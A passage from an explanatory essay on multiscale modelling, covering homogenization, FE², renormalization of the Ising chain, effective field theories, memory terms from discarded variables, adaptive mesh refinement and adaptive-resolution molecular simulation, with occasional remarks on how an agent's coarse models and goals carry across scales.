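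The corrector φ can restore a peak in the gradient that the coarse model loses. Multiplying the coarse gradient by 1 + φ′ gives a local gradient 1.8 times as large in one material and 0.2 times as large in the other. This disaggregation requires the solution to the cell problem. An agent worried about cracks could keep the coarse model of the bar and store one extra number, an upper limit of 1.5/1.8 = 0.83 on the coarse gradient.

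An agent that forgot the layers, or never knew about them, couldn't do this. The highest gradient is 1.8 in the layered bar and 1 in a uniform bar with conductivity 1.8. An agent that can't tell the bars apart must give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.4 about one of them. Measuring temperatures may not help. Nolen and colleagues show that detailed and homogenized permeabilities produce nearly the same data when ε is small, even though the permeabilities are not close. An agent could therefore learn an excellent coarse model from its observations without finding any evidence in them that the peaks exist.

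### Materials that do not repeat

Concrete, bone and rock have no repeating unit, so engineers solve the fine problem on a sample called a representative volume element. Geers and colleagues list several definitions of this element. Hill (1963) required it to be large enough to represent the whole range of microstructures and make boundary effects negligible. Drugan and Willis (1996) defined it as the smallest sample that gives the mean response accurately enough. For a random material, only an infinitely large sample would be perfectly representative.

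A sample of the layered bar can mislead if it is cut in the wrong place. One pair of layers is fully representative, but a sample of one and a half pairs, with a poor conductor at each end, has a conductivity of 1.42, and ten and a half pairs still give only 1.73. A sample that is large enough for one property may also be too small for another. According to TU Delft's textbook, rock often needs a larger sample for its permeability to water than for its porosity, the share of its volume that is empty. Permeability depends on how the empty spaces connect as well as how much empty space there is.

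The modeller must also decide what happens at the edge of the sample. According to Geers and colleagues, making the edge deform exactly as the coarse model does usually makes the sample too stiff, because the edge can't adjust to the local detail. Applying uniform forces to the edge usually makes it too soft. Periodic conditions, which require opposite edges to deviate from the coarse model in the same way, tend to give better estimates for a sample of a given size. In the bar, the edge of a unit is two points, so fixing their temperatures gives the same result as requiring them to deviate equally from the coarse model, 1.8.

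### Solving a fine model at every coarse point

For the bar, one cell problem gives a conductivity that holds everywhere. When a metal bends permanently, its response at each point depends on what has already happened there, so a modeller may be unable to write down a coarse law in advance. The FE² method instead computes the response as it is needed. "FE" stands for finite elements, the standard technique of dividing an object into small pieces and approximating the solution on each. The square means that one finite element calculation runs inside another.

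Geers and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. The coarse calculation estimates the deformation at each of its integration points, the places where it needs to know how the material responds.
2. The program applies that deformation to the boundary of a representative volume element attached to the point.
3. It solves the fine model inside the element, averages the stress, and works out how the stress would change if the deformation changed slightly.
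4. The coarse calculation uses these results to check whether its forces balance. If they don't, it adjusts the deformation and repeats the loop.

Heat problems work in the same way. The coarse model passes the temperature gradient to the fine model, which returns the heat flux. If conductivity depends on temperature, the fine model must also receive the temperature itself. One solution that Geers and colleagues cite is to require the average heat stored in the sample to equal the heat stored at the coarse point.

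The method takes a lot of computation. A coarse mesh with 10,000 integration points needs 10,000 fine solutions in each iteration, although separate processors can compute them at the same time. Resolving the detail everywhere would still take far more computation, because the samples cover only a small part of the object. The modeller can also recover detail that averaging removed. *The Heterogeneous Multiscale Finite Element Method* (Eidel and Fischer, 2017) describes a last step that applies the final coarse deformation to the samples once more and reads off the local stresses and strains. An engineer worried about cracking can look for peaks in these values.

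### How accurate is it?

Engineers developed FE² without general error estimates. Mathematicians separately developed a very similar method, the heterogeneous multiscale method, and proved error estimates for it. Fischer and Eidel (2018), in *Convergence and Error Analysis of FE-HMM/FE2 for Energetically Consistent Micro-Coupling Conditions*, treat the two methods as equivalent for elastic solids under small deformations and test the estimates numerically. The total error combines the errors from the coarse mesh and the fine mesh with a modelling error from the choice of sample and boundary conditions.

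With the simplest elements, the fine-mesh error should in theory have an order of 2, which means that halving the mesh spacing cuts the error to a quarter. Fischer and Eidel measured an order of 2.02 when the stiffness varied smoothly like a sine wave. For a stiff square inclusion in a softer material, the order was only about 1.4, so halving the spacing left 38% of the error. In the hardest case, a chessboard of two materials with one 50 times as stiff as the other, the coarse stiffness coefficients converged with orders of 0.62 to 0.72 under periodic conditions, so each halving left more than 60% of the error.

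The sudden jumps in stiffness caused the slowdown. When stiffness varied smoothly, the method kept its full order of convergence, even with the stiffest part 25 times as stiff as the softest. More sophisticated elements didn't help where stiffness jumped. The chessboard results also contradicted the usual advice on boundary conditions. On the coarsest mesh, periodic conditions gave errors of about 50% in the stiffness coefficients, compared with 8–21% for prescribed displacements and 7–12% for uniform forces.

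Refining both meshes doesn't remove the modelling error. If the modeller prescribes displacements at the sample's edge, the error shrinks only as the sample grows, roughly in proportion to the size of a repeating unit divided by the size of the sample. With periodic conditions and a whole number of repeating units in the sample, the error is zero.

These figures measure how close the computed solution is to the homogenized one. They leave out the difference between the homogenized solution and the real, detailed material. In the bar with one pair of layers, an exact calculation with conductivity 1.8 would still overestimate the peak temperature by 54%.

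### Where the method breaks down

When someone bends a paper clip, part of the work goes into elastic strain, which springs back, and part into plastic strain, which remains. The Hill–Mandel condition compares only the total work. In *Thermodynamic Framework of Multiscale Homogenization Schemes for Dissipative Materials*, Lopez Rivarola, Etse and Folino (2017) show that this condition is in general necessary but not sufficient for materials that dissipate energy. The energy dissipated in the coarse model must also equal the average dissipated in the fine one. They derive this result but don't measure how large the error from using the Hill–Mandel condition alone is in practice.

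A small example shows how the energy can come out wrong. Two bars of equal size, with stiffnesses 1 and 3, lie side by side and are both stretched to a strain of 2. The stiffer bar yields and takes on a plastic strain of 1, while the other stays elastic.

- In the fine model, the elastic strains are 2 and 1, so the mean elastic strain is 1.5 and the mean plastic strain is 0.5.
- The stresses are 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3, with a mean of 2.5. A coarse bar has the mean stiffness of 2, so it springs back by 2.5/2 = 1.25 when released and keeps a plastic strain of 0.75.

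The total strain is 2 in both models, but the models divide it differently into elastic and plastic parts. When the pair is released, the bars pull against each other and can't fully relax. The fine model stores 1.75 units of energy per unit of volume (half the stiffness times the square of the elastic strain, averaged over the bars), but the coarse bar's spring-back accounts for only 1.56. The remaining 0.19 stays locked in the material. A coarse model could match the total work exactly but still wrongly count this energy as lost. The error would matter to anyone who wants to know how much heat the stretching produces, or whether the locked-in stress will later cause a crack.

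Cracks cause a more basic problem, because there may be no representative sample. Suppose that breaking a material takes 1 unit of energy per unit of cracked area. If a single crack runs across a cube with sides of length 1, the energy per unit of volume is 1. In a cube with sides of length 10, the crack has an area of 100 in a volume of 1,000, so the energy per unit of volume is 0.1, and it keeps falling as the cube grows. With standard methods, the coarse prediction therefore depends on the size of the sample the modeller chose. Blanco, Sánchez and colleagues (2016), in *Variational foundations and generalized unified theory of RVE-based multiscale models*, describe this as a central difficulty in modelling how materials fail.

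Turteltaub and Suárez-Millán (2020), in *Energetically-consistent multiscale analysis of fracture in composites materials*, separate the crack from the material around it. They average over the crack's surface instead of the sample's volume, and require the coarse crack to dissipate energy at the same rate as all the fine cracks together. This is a Hill–Mandel condition for surfaces, in which the product is the force on the crack times the speed at which it opens.

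Turteltaub and Suárez-Millán found two ways to satisfy the energy condition exactly, which generally give different coarse laws. Suppose the average force on a crack is 2 and the average opening speed is 1, but the average product is 3, because the parts that open fastest carry the most force. We can either keep the speed at 1 and raise the force to 3, or keep the force at 2 and raise the speed to 1.5. In simulations of carbon-fibre composites, adjusting the force made it fluctuate rapidly. Adjusting the opening gave a smoother law, which they prefer, but its openings could differ from the true average. An agent that cares only about the energy a part absorbs as it breaks can use either law. If it cares about how wide the crack gets, it can't choose between them using the energy condition alone.

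Scale separation can also fail without any crack. Geers and colleagues give the examples of fine structures that buckle together and features that connect across long distances, such as a chain of pores running through a rock. One remedy is to pass more information down to the sample, including how the coarse gradient changes across it. Such higher-order models help when the gap between the scales is too narrow, and Blanco and colleagues note that they can capture size effects that the ordinary method misses. Some systems have no gap because they vary at every length from the smallest to the largest. For these, physicists often use renormalization, which removes detail a little at a time.

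## How does physics carry quantities from one scale to another?

Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, its atoms line up in patches of every size, from a few atoms across to nearly the whole sample. Physicists study such a system using renormalization, in which they remove only the finest detail, work out a model for what remains, and repeat the step on that model.

### Removing every second spin

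Physicists often introduce the method with the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of "spins" that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree. An arrangement of spins *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on has a probability proportional to

exp(*K*(*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₂*s*₃ + …)),

where the coupling *K* is large in a cold chain and small in a hot one.

Holovatch, in *Introduction to renormalization*, removes every second spin by summing over its two possible values. If the removed spin's neighbours agree, the sum is e^(2*K*) + e^(−2*K*), and if they disagree it is 2. With *K* = 1 these are 7.52 and 2, so summing out the spin favours agreement between its neighbours by a factor of 3.76. A direct coupling *K*′ between them would favour agreement by a factor of e^(2*K*′), which equals 3.76 when *K*′ is about 0.66. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024)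 gives the general rule:

tanh *K*′ = (tanh *K*)².

Repeating the step reduces the coupling to 0.35 and then 0.11, so the remaining spins become nearly independent. Each step still preserves the correlations between them exactly. In the original chain, the product of two spins two places apart averages (tanh 1)² = 0.58. After the first step, the same two spins are neighbours with a coupling of 0.66, and their product averages tanh 0.66 = 0.58.

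### The measured quantity has to change too

Suppose an experimenter wants the total magnetisation, which is the sum of all the spins. The coarse chain contains only half of them. Summing that half leaves out the removed spins, and doubling the result assumes that they all matched their neighbours.

The correct estimate uses the expected value of each removed spin. With no external magnetic field, this is tanh 2*K* if both neighbours point up, −tanh 2*K* if both point down, and 0 if they disagree. In every case it equals tanh 2*K* times the average of the two neighbours. Each remaining spin is a neighbour of two removed ones and contributes half of each average, so

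expected total magnetisation = (1 + tanh 2*K*) × sum of the remaining spins.

For *K* = 1, the multiplier is 1.96 after one step, 3.67 after two and 5.89 after three, although by then each remaining spin stands for eight original ones. It never exceeds 7.39, because a spin carries almost no information about spins far away from it. In an external field, the formula gains a constant and a term in the product of the neighbours.

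A goal that is not linear in the spins also depends on how the removed spins fluctuate around their expected values. The table gives averages for a ring of 1,000 spins with *K* = 1, after one step.

| Quantity | Original chain | Same formula applied to the coarse chain | Rewritten formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two spins two places apart | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Square of the total magnetisation | 7,389 | 1,881 | 7,389 |
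| Neighbouring pairs that disagree | 119 | 105 | 119 |

Multiplying the remaining sum by 1.96 and squaring the result gives an average of 7,256, which is still 133 too low. The missing 133 is the variance of the removed spins, which is 0.07 for each spin between agreeing neighbours and 1 for each spin between disagreeing ones.

The loss is larger for disagreeing pairs. The coarse chain lacks 14 of them, which come from removed spins that pointed against two agreeing neighbours. Filling in each removed spin with its most likely value would miss all 14, a loss of 12%. An agent that coarsens its model but keeps its old formula for value therefore ends up with a different goal, even when the coarse model is exact.

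### Which details fade?

The chain is unusually simple. According to *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021), renormalization generally produces new terms with new couplings, and exact cases are rare. On a square grid, for example, summing out a spin links all four of its neighbours, including pairs that had no direct coupling before. Physicists must drop most of the new terms, so they need to know which ones matter.

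Physicists look for fixed points, which are models that the renormalization step leaves unchanged. As Holovatch explains, each step halves the correlation length (the distance over which spins influence each other, measured in spacings between spins). At a fixed point, halving must leave this length unchanged, so it is either zero or infinite. An infinite length marks a critical point such as the magnet's. Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies a small change in the model by a constant factor. A term is relevant if its factor is greater than 1 and irrelevant if it is less than 1. After ten steps, a term that doubles each time has grown 1,024-fold, while one that halves each time has shrunk to 1/1,024 of its original size.

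This explains a surprising regularity called universality. Carbon dioxide's liquid and gas become indistinguishable at its critical point, about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres. Near that point, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to the distance from the critical temperature raised to the power 0.326. Holovatch lists xenon and magnets such as iron fluoride in the same universality class, so the same power describes how their order disappears. In each, halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the order by about 20%. The differences between the substances' atoms affect their large-scale behavior only through irrelevant terms. A better theory of those atoms could change many of these terms without changing the power.

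The critical temperature depends on the atoms, so universality applies to only some coarse quantities. Some changes in detail also alter the power. For example, randomly replacing some magnetic atoms with non-magnetic ones changes it in magnets whose spins point along a single axis, but not in those whose spins can turn freely in a plane or in space.

### A theory for a limited range of energies

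Particle physicists use similar reasoning to build theories that leave out what happens at very short distances, which correspond to high energies. In the method presented in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018), the physicist chooses what the theory will describe, lists every interaction that the symmetries allow, and sorts the list by powers of *p*/Λ. Here *p* is the energy of the process and Λ is the energy at which the missing detail becomes important.

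The list of allowed terms is enough to work out how a neutral atom's scattering of visible light depends on frequency. The leading terms contain the square of the electric field or of the magnetic field. Each field contributes a factor of the light's frequency, so the scattering amplitude grows as frequency squared and the scattered intensity as frequency to the fourth power. Blue light has about twice the frequency of red and scatters about 16 times as strongly, which is why the sky is blue. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the electrons move inside the atom.

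Getting the symmetries wrong can ruin such an estimate. Light also scatters very weakly off light, and Manohar compares the correct leading term for this scattering with one that violates gauge invariance, the symmetry that limits how electromagnetic potentials can appear in a theory. The wrong term overestimates the scattering by the eighth power of the ratio of the electron's rest energy to the photon's energy, which is about 5 × 10⁴⁵ for photons of one electronvolt.

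The list leaves the size of each term open. Physicists fix the sizes by matching, which means choosing them so that the effective theory and the full theory give the same observable results. A muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays through a W boson of mass *M*, about 80 GeV in energy units. Apart from numerical factors, the full theory gives the interaction a strength of *g*²/(*M*² − *p*²). The effective theory has no W boson and uses a constant *G*. Matching at low energy gives *G* = *g*²/*M*², and then

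*g*²/(*M*² − *p*²) = *G*(1 + *p*²/*M*² + *p*⁴/*M*⁴ + …).

Keeping only *G* gives a relative error of *p*²/*M*². For muon decay, the error is at most about two parts in a million. At 40 GeV it is 25%, and including the next term reduces it to 6%.

Matching can also use measurements alone. Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of this kind in 1933, long before anyone knew of the W boson. The muon's measured lifetime fixes *G*, and the theory then predicts the energies of the electrons that the decay produces.

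An effective theory can describe different objects from the full theory. Chiral perturbation theory describes pions and protons instead of the quarks and gluons of the full theory. In 1966, physicists calculated how pions scatter without the theory of quarks and gluons, which came later and didn't make their calculations obsolete.

Which terms to keep depends on the quantity of interest. In hydrogen, the weak nuclear force shifts the energy levels by only about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, so almost every calculation can omit it. But Manohar notes that the weak force is the leading cause of the small differences between atomic processes and their mirror images. In physics, "irrelevant" describes how a term's size changes with scale, so an irrelevant term can still determine the quantity an agent cares about.

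### When can heavy particles be ignored?

Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that heavy particles often have little effect at low energies. Under their decoupling theorem, as stated in *Effective Field Theory*, the effects either shrink as inverse powers of the heavy masses or amount to changes in the couplings and fields of the low-energy theory. Manohar calculates how a heavy charged particle affects the way the strength of electric charge varies with energy. At an energy of a tenth of the particle's mass, its contribution to this variation is only about 1/500 of its contribution at high energies.

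The theorem has conditions. *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* lists three:

- The full theory must be renormalizable, so that a finite number of parameters can absorb the infinities in its calculations.
- It must have no spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the lowest-energy state lacks a symmetry that the laws have.
- It must have no chiral fermions, which are matter particles whose left- and right-handed forms interact differently.

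The couplings must also stay fixed as the heavy mass grows. This condition fails when a particle gets its mass from the Higgs field, because its mass is then proportional to its coupling to that field. A heavier particle therefore couples more strongly, which can cancel the suppression. *Effect of heavy particles in low-energy light-particle processes*, published in 1979, finds that in this kind of theory, processes involving a light Higgs particle are sensitive to heavy matter particles.

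Physicists can sometimes write an effective theory even when decoupling fails. Hsu (1993) shows that in weakly coupled four-dimensional models, local interactions among the light fields can always account for the heavy particles' effects. But in a model with one dimension of space and one of time, no local effective theory seems to exist.

Even when decoupling holds, low-energy predictions are insensitive to heavy particles only if their inputs come from low-energy measurements. Manohar gives an example in which one instead fixes the strength of the strong nuclear force at very high energy and calculates its strength at lower energies. The predicted proton mass is then proportional to the top quark's mass to the power 2/27, so doubling the top mass would make protons, and therefore steel, about 5% heavier. Bridge-builders avoid this problem because they weigh steel instead of calculating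 its weight from high-energy physics. An agent can likewise protect a coarse model from revisions to the fine one by measuring the coarse parameters directly.

Physicists disagree about how much this move achieves for the Higgs particle, whose calculated mass seems to depend strongly on any much heavier particles. Choi (2024) argues in *Renormalization, Decoupling and the Hierarchy Problem* that if the measured Higgs mass is used as an input, the remaining corrections shrink as the inverse square of the heavy particle's mass. Choi leaves open why the Higgs mass is small.

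### Conservation laws, gaps and cut-offs

A conserved quantity is one of the safest things to carry between scales. The total energy of an isolated system is the same however coarsely one divides the system, and it doesn't change with time. But a new fine-scale model may show that the conservation law was only approximate.

Whether an approximate conservation law still holds after a change of theory depends on which violations the new theory permits. Baryon number, which counts protons and similar particles, is an example. Grand unified theories, which treat several forces as aspects of one, allow protons to decay. The symmetries of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, allow the interactions behind this decay only in terms suppressed by at least Λ², where Λ is the energy scale of the new theory. With Λ at 10¹⁵ GeV, Manohar estimates a proton lifetime of about 10³⁰ years.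 If a new theory allowed a term suppressed by only one power of Λ, the lifetime would be about a year, which experiments rule out.

Effective theories become less accurate as the gap between scales narrows. In chiral perturbation theory, the corrections are about 1.4% for pions but roughly 20% for kaons, which are three and a half times as heavy. Near the cutoff scale Λ, each term in the expansion can be as large as the ones before it, so the error from leaving out later terms is no longer bounded.

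The method of removing detail can break a symmetry. If a modeller replaces open ground with a grid and measures distance along the grid lines, the distance between opposite corners of a one-metre square becomes 2 metres instead of 1.41. A finer grid doesn't help, because the route still follows the same two directions.

Particle physicists face this problem when they use a cut-off or another device to keep their calculations finite. *Chiral Symmetries in the Standard Model of Particle Physics and its Extensions* (Ferrando Solera, 2026) examines a device that temporarily changes the number of dimensions. For theories that treat left- and right-handed particles differently, the only known mathematically consistent version breaks gauge invariance. Physicists can restore gauge invariance by adding suitable correction terms, provided the theory has no anomalies, which are violations that such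 terms can't remove.

### Discarded variables return as memory and noise

Leaving out a variable can also make a coarse model depend on the past. Consider a household that records the air temperature *x* in a room but not the wall temperature *y*, both in degrees above the outdoor temperature. Suppose they change per hour as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *y*

d*y*/d*t* = 0.1*x* − 0.2*y*.

Solving the second equation for *y* and substituting the result into the first gives

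d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(*t*) + 0.1 ∫₀ᵗ e^(−0.2*s*) *x*(*t* − *s*) d*s* + e^(−0.2*t*) *y*(0).

The wall temperature now appears only as its starting value. The first term on the right depends on the present air temperature. The integral is a memory term, because the walls store heat from earlier hours. The last term depends on the walls' starting temperature, and a household that doesn't know that temperature must treat the term as noise.

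Air temperature alone can't distinguish a room with warm walls from one with cold walls, though the two can cool at very different rates. If the air and walls both start 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, the air is still 19.3 degrees above it an hour later. If a heater has just warmed the air by 20 degrees but the walls are still at the outdoor temperature, the air falls to 7.9 degrees above it in the same hour.

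Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori generalized this calculation in the 1960s. Their formalism rewrites the equation for a chosen quantity as a drift, a memory term and a fluctuating force. The memory term involves only past values of the variables the model keeps, and researchers often interpret the force as noise from uncertain starting conditions (*A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems*, 2016). A rigorous derivation exists for Mori's version, but no general one exists yet for Zwanzig's (Widder and Schilling, *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*, 2026).

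The rewritten equation doesn't reduce the computation by itself, because calculating the fluctuating force exactly requires the full initial state. Modellers usually replace the force with a random process that has similar statistics. This replacement often relies on the force varying much faster than the quantity of interest, which Widder and Schilling warn is not guaranteed. They also show that a simulation using Mori's equation and Gaussian noise only reproduces the averages and correlations that the modeller supplied. It can't predict what the system would do under conditions where those statistics are unknown.

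Memory is easy to handle when the discarded variables settle quickly. If the walls responded within seconds, their temperature would follow the air's, and the household could account for them by changing the coefficient of *x*. With slow walls, the household needs a record of past air temperatures or an estimate of the wall temperature. One extra number is enough here because the memory fades exponentially, but a system with many hidden parts may need many more.

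Choosing a different variable can remove the memory. Widder and Schilling call the memory term a coupling term, because it reflects how the kept and discarded parts affect each other, and they construct a split for which it vanishes. In the room, the combination *x* + 9.1*y* falls by 8.6% every hour, whatever the separate temperatures of the air and walls, so a household could forecast it perfectly from its present value. But the combination is the same when the air is at 20 degrees and the walls at 18 as when the air is at 1.8 and the walls at 20, so the household couldn't tell from it whether the room is warm.

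## How can two levels of detail run side by side?

Homogenization and renormalization replace the fine model throughout a system. But an engineer studying a crack in a metal plate needs to model the atoms at the crack's tip, where bonds break, while a coarse model describes the rest of the plate well. A concurrent method runs the fine model in one region and the coarse model everywhere else, in the same simulation. Wu, Tuković and colleagues consider this approach attractive when the scales don't separate or when the quantity of interest lies at the fine scale, as it does for a growing crack (*Hierarchical RVE-Based Multiscale Modelling of Non-Linear Heterogeneous Materials*, 2021).

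The two models must then exchange matter, momentum and energy across a border that doesn't exist in the real plate. Many of the faults in these simulations start at that border.

### Refining part of a grid

Simulations of gas flow often divide space into cells and track how much mass, momentum and energy each cell holds. A shock wave needs small cells, but the calm air ahead of it doesn't. Berger and Oliger, in *Adaptive Mesh Refinement for Hyperbolic Partial Differential Equations*, lay patches of finer cells over a coarse grid and move the patches as the flow changes. If a patch has cells a quarter as wide, it also takes four time steps for each coarse one. The program repeats a cycle:

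1. **Refine.** It estimates the error on the existing grids and places patches where the error is too large. Each patch includes a margin, so that a moving shock stays inside it until the program next moves the patches, typically after three or four steps.
2. **Advance.** It moves the coarse grid forward by one step, then the patch by four short steps to the same time. Where the patch needs values from beyond its edge, the program interpolates them from the coarse grid.
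3. **Synchronise.** It overwrites the coarse values under the patch with the fine ones.

A patch can contain finer patches, which go through the same cycle. Berger and Oliger warn that without the third step, the coarse solution under a patch can become so smeared that refinement no longer seems necessary. An agent that never updated its coarse model from its fine one could likewise drop the detail just because the coarse model no longer represented it.

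Overwriting the coarse values doesn't keep the totals right, because the two grids calculate different flows across their shared border. Suppose a coarse cell lies just to the left of a patch. The coarse grid calculates that 1.00 units of gas flow from the cell into the patch in one step. The patch covers the same time in four shorter steps and calculates flows of 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.26, which total 0.95. The cell has lost 1.00 and the patch has gained 0.95, so 0.05 units have vanished. After 1,000 such steps, 50 units would be missing.

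Berger and Colella (1989), in *Local Adaptive Mesh Refinement for Shock Hydrodynamics*, fix this with a running total for each piece of the border. The total starts at −1.00, the program adds the four fine flows, and it ends at −0.05. The program then returns the missing 0.05 to the coarse cell:

corrected amount = provisional amount + coarse outflow − sum of fine outflows.

This correction took only about 0.3% of a typical run. *A fully conservative discrete velocity Boltzmann solver with parallel adaptive mesh refinement* (2025) still uses the same kind of running total.

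Conservation alone doesn't show which flow was right, because changing the patch's gain to 1.00 would also have conserved the total. The method assumes that the finer grid is more accurate. That is reasonable when both grids solve the same equations, but the combat models showed that more detailed models aren't always more accurate.

Berger and Colella also replace each coarse value under a fine patch with the average of the fine cells that cover it. This keeps the total but loses any peak, which nobody can recover from the coarse grid once the program removes the patch.

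The physics also limits what the correction can conserve. In *Three-Dimensional General-Relativistic Hydrodynamic Simulations of Binary Neutron Star Coalescence and Stellar Collapse* (2012), it conserves the fluid's rest mass, but conserves momentum and energy only where the effects of general relativity are absent. A fluid in strongly curved spacetime doesn't conserve momentum and energy by itself, so forcing their totals to stay constant would introduce an error.

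In Berger and Colella's main test, a shock hit a sloping wall, and the finest cells covered about 10% of the area. They estimate that a uniformly fine grid would have taken about eight times as much computing time. Even with exact conservation, a shock moving at ten times the speed of sound set off false waves behind it when they forced it to pass from a fine grid to a coarse one. Any grid calculates the flow near a shock slightly wrongly. On a uniform grid these errors cancel from one cell edge to the next, but at a border the errors on the two grids differ and don't cancel. The false waves grow with the strength of the shock, so Berger and Colella advise refining a strong shock along its whole length or not at all.

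### Molecules that change resolution

In a liquid, the molecules themselves wander from one region to the other. Praprotnik, Delle Site and Kremer, in *Adaptive Resolution Molecular Dynamics Simulation*, let them change their level of detail on the way. Their method, AdResS, describes a molecule as four atoms in the fine region and as a single ball in the coarse one. In a transition zone between the two, a weight *w* rises smoothly from 0 on the coarse side to 1 on the fine side. If two molecules have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the force between them is

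*F* = *w*₁*w*₂*A* + (1 − *w*₁*w*₂)*C*,

where *A* is the force from the atomistic model and *C* the force from the coarse one. With weights of 0.5 and 0.8, an atomistic force of 10 and a coarse force of 5, the result is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Each molecule feels this force in the opposite direction from the other, as Newton's third law requires, so their total momentum doesn't change.

A ball that enters the transition zone needs four atoms, but the coarse model doesn't record where they should be. The program gives the molecule a random orientation, so the orientation it had when it last left the fine region is lost. The program also copies the internal motion of a random molecule from the fine region, adjusting it to preserve the entering molecule's momentum exactly. This disaggregation preserves the molecule's internal energy only on average.

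Praprotnik and colleagues tested the method on 5,001 molecules and compared the results with an all-atom simulation of the same liquid. Widths and other figures here are in the simulation's own units.

| Quantity | All-atom | Zone of width 2.5 | Zone of width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pressure | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.391 |
| Density error in the zone | – | about 5%, up and down | about 5%, a dip |

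In zones narrower than 2.5, molecules had too little room and time to adjust to their neighbours, and the method failed. Wider zones weren't better, because a fluid of half-and-half molecules has a higher pressure than either pure model. The test measured accuracy but not time saved, because the program kept all four atoms of every molecule throughout for convenience.

The method also needs a thermostat, which adds random kicks and friction to hold the temperature steady. Without one, molecules diffused at a rate of 0.24 in the atomistic model and 0.30 in the coarse one. With it, the rates were 0.12 and 0.14, and the combined simulation gave 0.13. The thermostat brought the two rates closer together by slowing diffusion in both models. That is acceptable for calculating the liquid's pressure, but an estimate of how fast molecules spread would be too low by nearly half.

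### Energy or momentum?

AdResS needs a thermostat because its blended forces don't come from any energy function. For example, two molecules might start close together in the fine region and move apart, with their repulsion doing 3 units of work. If both then move into the coarse region without changing the distance between them, the equal and opposite forces on them do no net work. Pushing them back together there takes only 2 units of work, because the coarse repulsion is softer. When they return to their starting positions, again with no net work, the circuit has produced 1 unit of energy.

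By the same argument, any other blend can conserve both momentum and energy only if the two models already agree. If the forces between two molecules always balance, moving the pair across the border while keeping the distance between them fixed takes no work. If there is also an energy function, the pair must have the same energy on both sides at every distance, and therefore the same forces.

One can choose energy instead, by blending the energies and deriving the forces from the result. Potestio, Fritsch and colleagues (2012), in *Hamiltonian adaptive resolution simulation for molecular liquids*, do this in a method called H-AdResS. Each molecule contributes

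λ*V*_fine + (1 − λ)*V*_coarse

to the total energy, where λ is its weight and the two *V*s are its energies of interaction in the two models. Its motion and its internal bonds contribute as usual. Because λ depends on position, differentiating this energy produces an extra force,

−(*V*_fine − *V*_coarse) × (slope of λ).

If a molecule's energy is 8 in the fine model and 5 in the coarse one, and λ rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, the extra force is −1.5. This force, which has no counterpart in the real liquid, pushes the molecule back towards the coarse region, and no opposite force acts on any other molecule.

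Delle Site (2007), in *Some fundamental problems for an energy conserving adaptive resolution molecular dynamics scheme*, had looked for blending functions that would make it vanish. These functions must satisfy a set of first-order equations, so their values at one edge of the zone determine them everywhere else, and in general they don't match the values required at the other edge. Adding another energy term inside the zone only moves the problem to that term. Delle Site concluded that a robust method of this kind was unlikely, if not impossible.

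Potestio and colleagues got round the obstacle by conserving momentum only on average, while still conserving energy at every step. They subtract an energy term that depends only on λ and cancels the extra force on average. If the average difference between the two energies is 3, the term adds a force of +1.5. A molecule whose difference is 4 still feels a leftover force of −0.5, and one whose difference is 2 feels +0.5. The term comes from the difference in free energy between the two models, which is the work needed to turn one fluid into the other at a fixed temperature. *Statistical Mechanics of Hamiltonian Adaptive Resolution Simulations* (2014) found that the total correction matched this difference within the margin of error and didn't depend on the width of the zone.

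An earlier energy-blending method tried to record the energy each molecule gained or lost as it changed resolution. According to *Adaptive Molecular Resolution Approach in Hamiltonian Form* (2016), later work showed that the method still didn't conserve energy, and that without a thermostat the system dissipated energy heavily. Flux correction works because the program puts the missing amount back into a cell instead of only recording it. The same paper also criticizes H-AdResS because its correction was added to the energy function afterwards and doesn't follow from first principles.

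Potestio and colleagues tested H-AdResS on the same kind of four-atom molecule. With a well-matched coarse model, it conserved energy without a thermostat, and the density in both regions stayed within 1% of the reference. They then deliberately chose a coarse model with too high a pressure. Without the correction, pressure and density both jumped at the border, and both were wrong in the fine region. One version of the correction equalised the pressures but not the densities, and another equalised the densities, apart from ripples of about 3% in the zone, but not the pressures. No correction at the border could equalise both, because the two models have different pressures at the same density.

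The choice between them depends on what the simulation is for. A user who cares only about the fine region can equalise the pressures and then change the number of molecules until the density there is right, leaving the coarse region with the wrong density. A mixture has more quantities to balance, and *Monte Carlo adaptive resolution simulation of multicomponent molecular liquids* (2013) uses a separate correction for each kind of molecule.

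### Checking what crosses the border

Newer versions of AdResS simplify the coarse region even further. *Reframing the coupling force of adaptive resolution simulation* (Hille and Klein, 2026) studies a version in which particles in the coarse region don't interact at all, and interactions switch on abruptly at the border. A particle can therefore enter almost on top of another, which would produce an enormous repulsion. The program caps the force and uses a thermostat to remove the excess energy in a buffer between the border and the region of interest.

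An added "thermodynamic force" corrects what remains. To find it, the program runs a short simulation, measures the density across the box, adjusts the force to push particles from crowded places towards empty ones, and repeats. In Hille and Klein's tests on a simple fluid at three combinations of temperature and density, this took seven rounds. They also show that much of the force replaces the average pull or push of neighbours missing beyond the border, which one can calculate in advance. That part fades to zero within one interaction range, so a buffer of that width is enough if the other disturbances fade within a shorter distance.

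Hille and Klein propose checking four things at the inner edge of the buffer: the density, the distribution of particle speeds, the average force across the edge, and how much the net number of crossings varies. The last check matters because if exactly ten particles entered and ten left at every moment, the average density would be right, but the number of particles inside would never fluctuate as it does in a real open system. None of the checks concerns the coarse region, which only has to supply the right particles.

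*NEP-CG and NEP-AACG* (2026) replaces hand-made blending with machine learning. A single model treats atoms and coarse beads as different species and learns the forces between them from simulations. The simulations hold these atoms and beads fixed and average the forces on them, so the model learns one free-energy surface that covers both levels. No border has to be designed, but the coupling is reliable only for arrangements similar to those in the training data.

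### Joining atoms to a continuum

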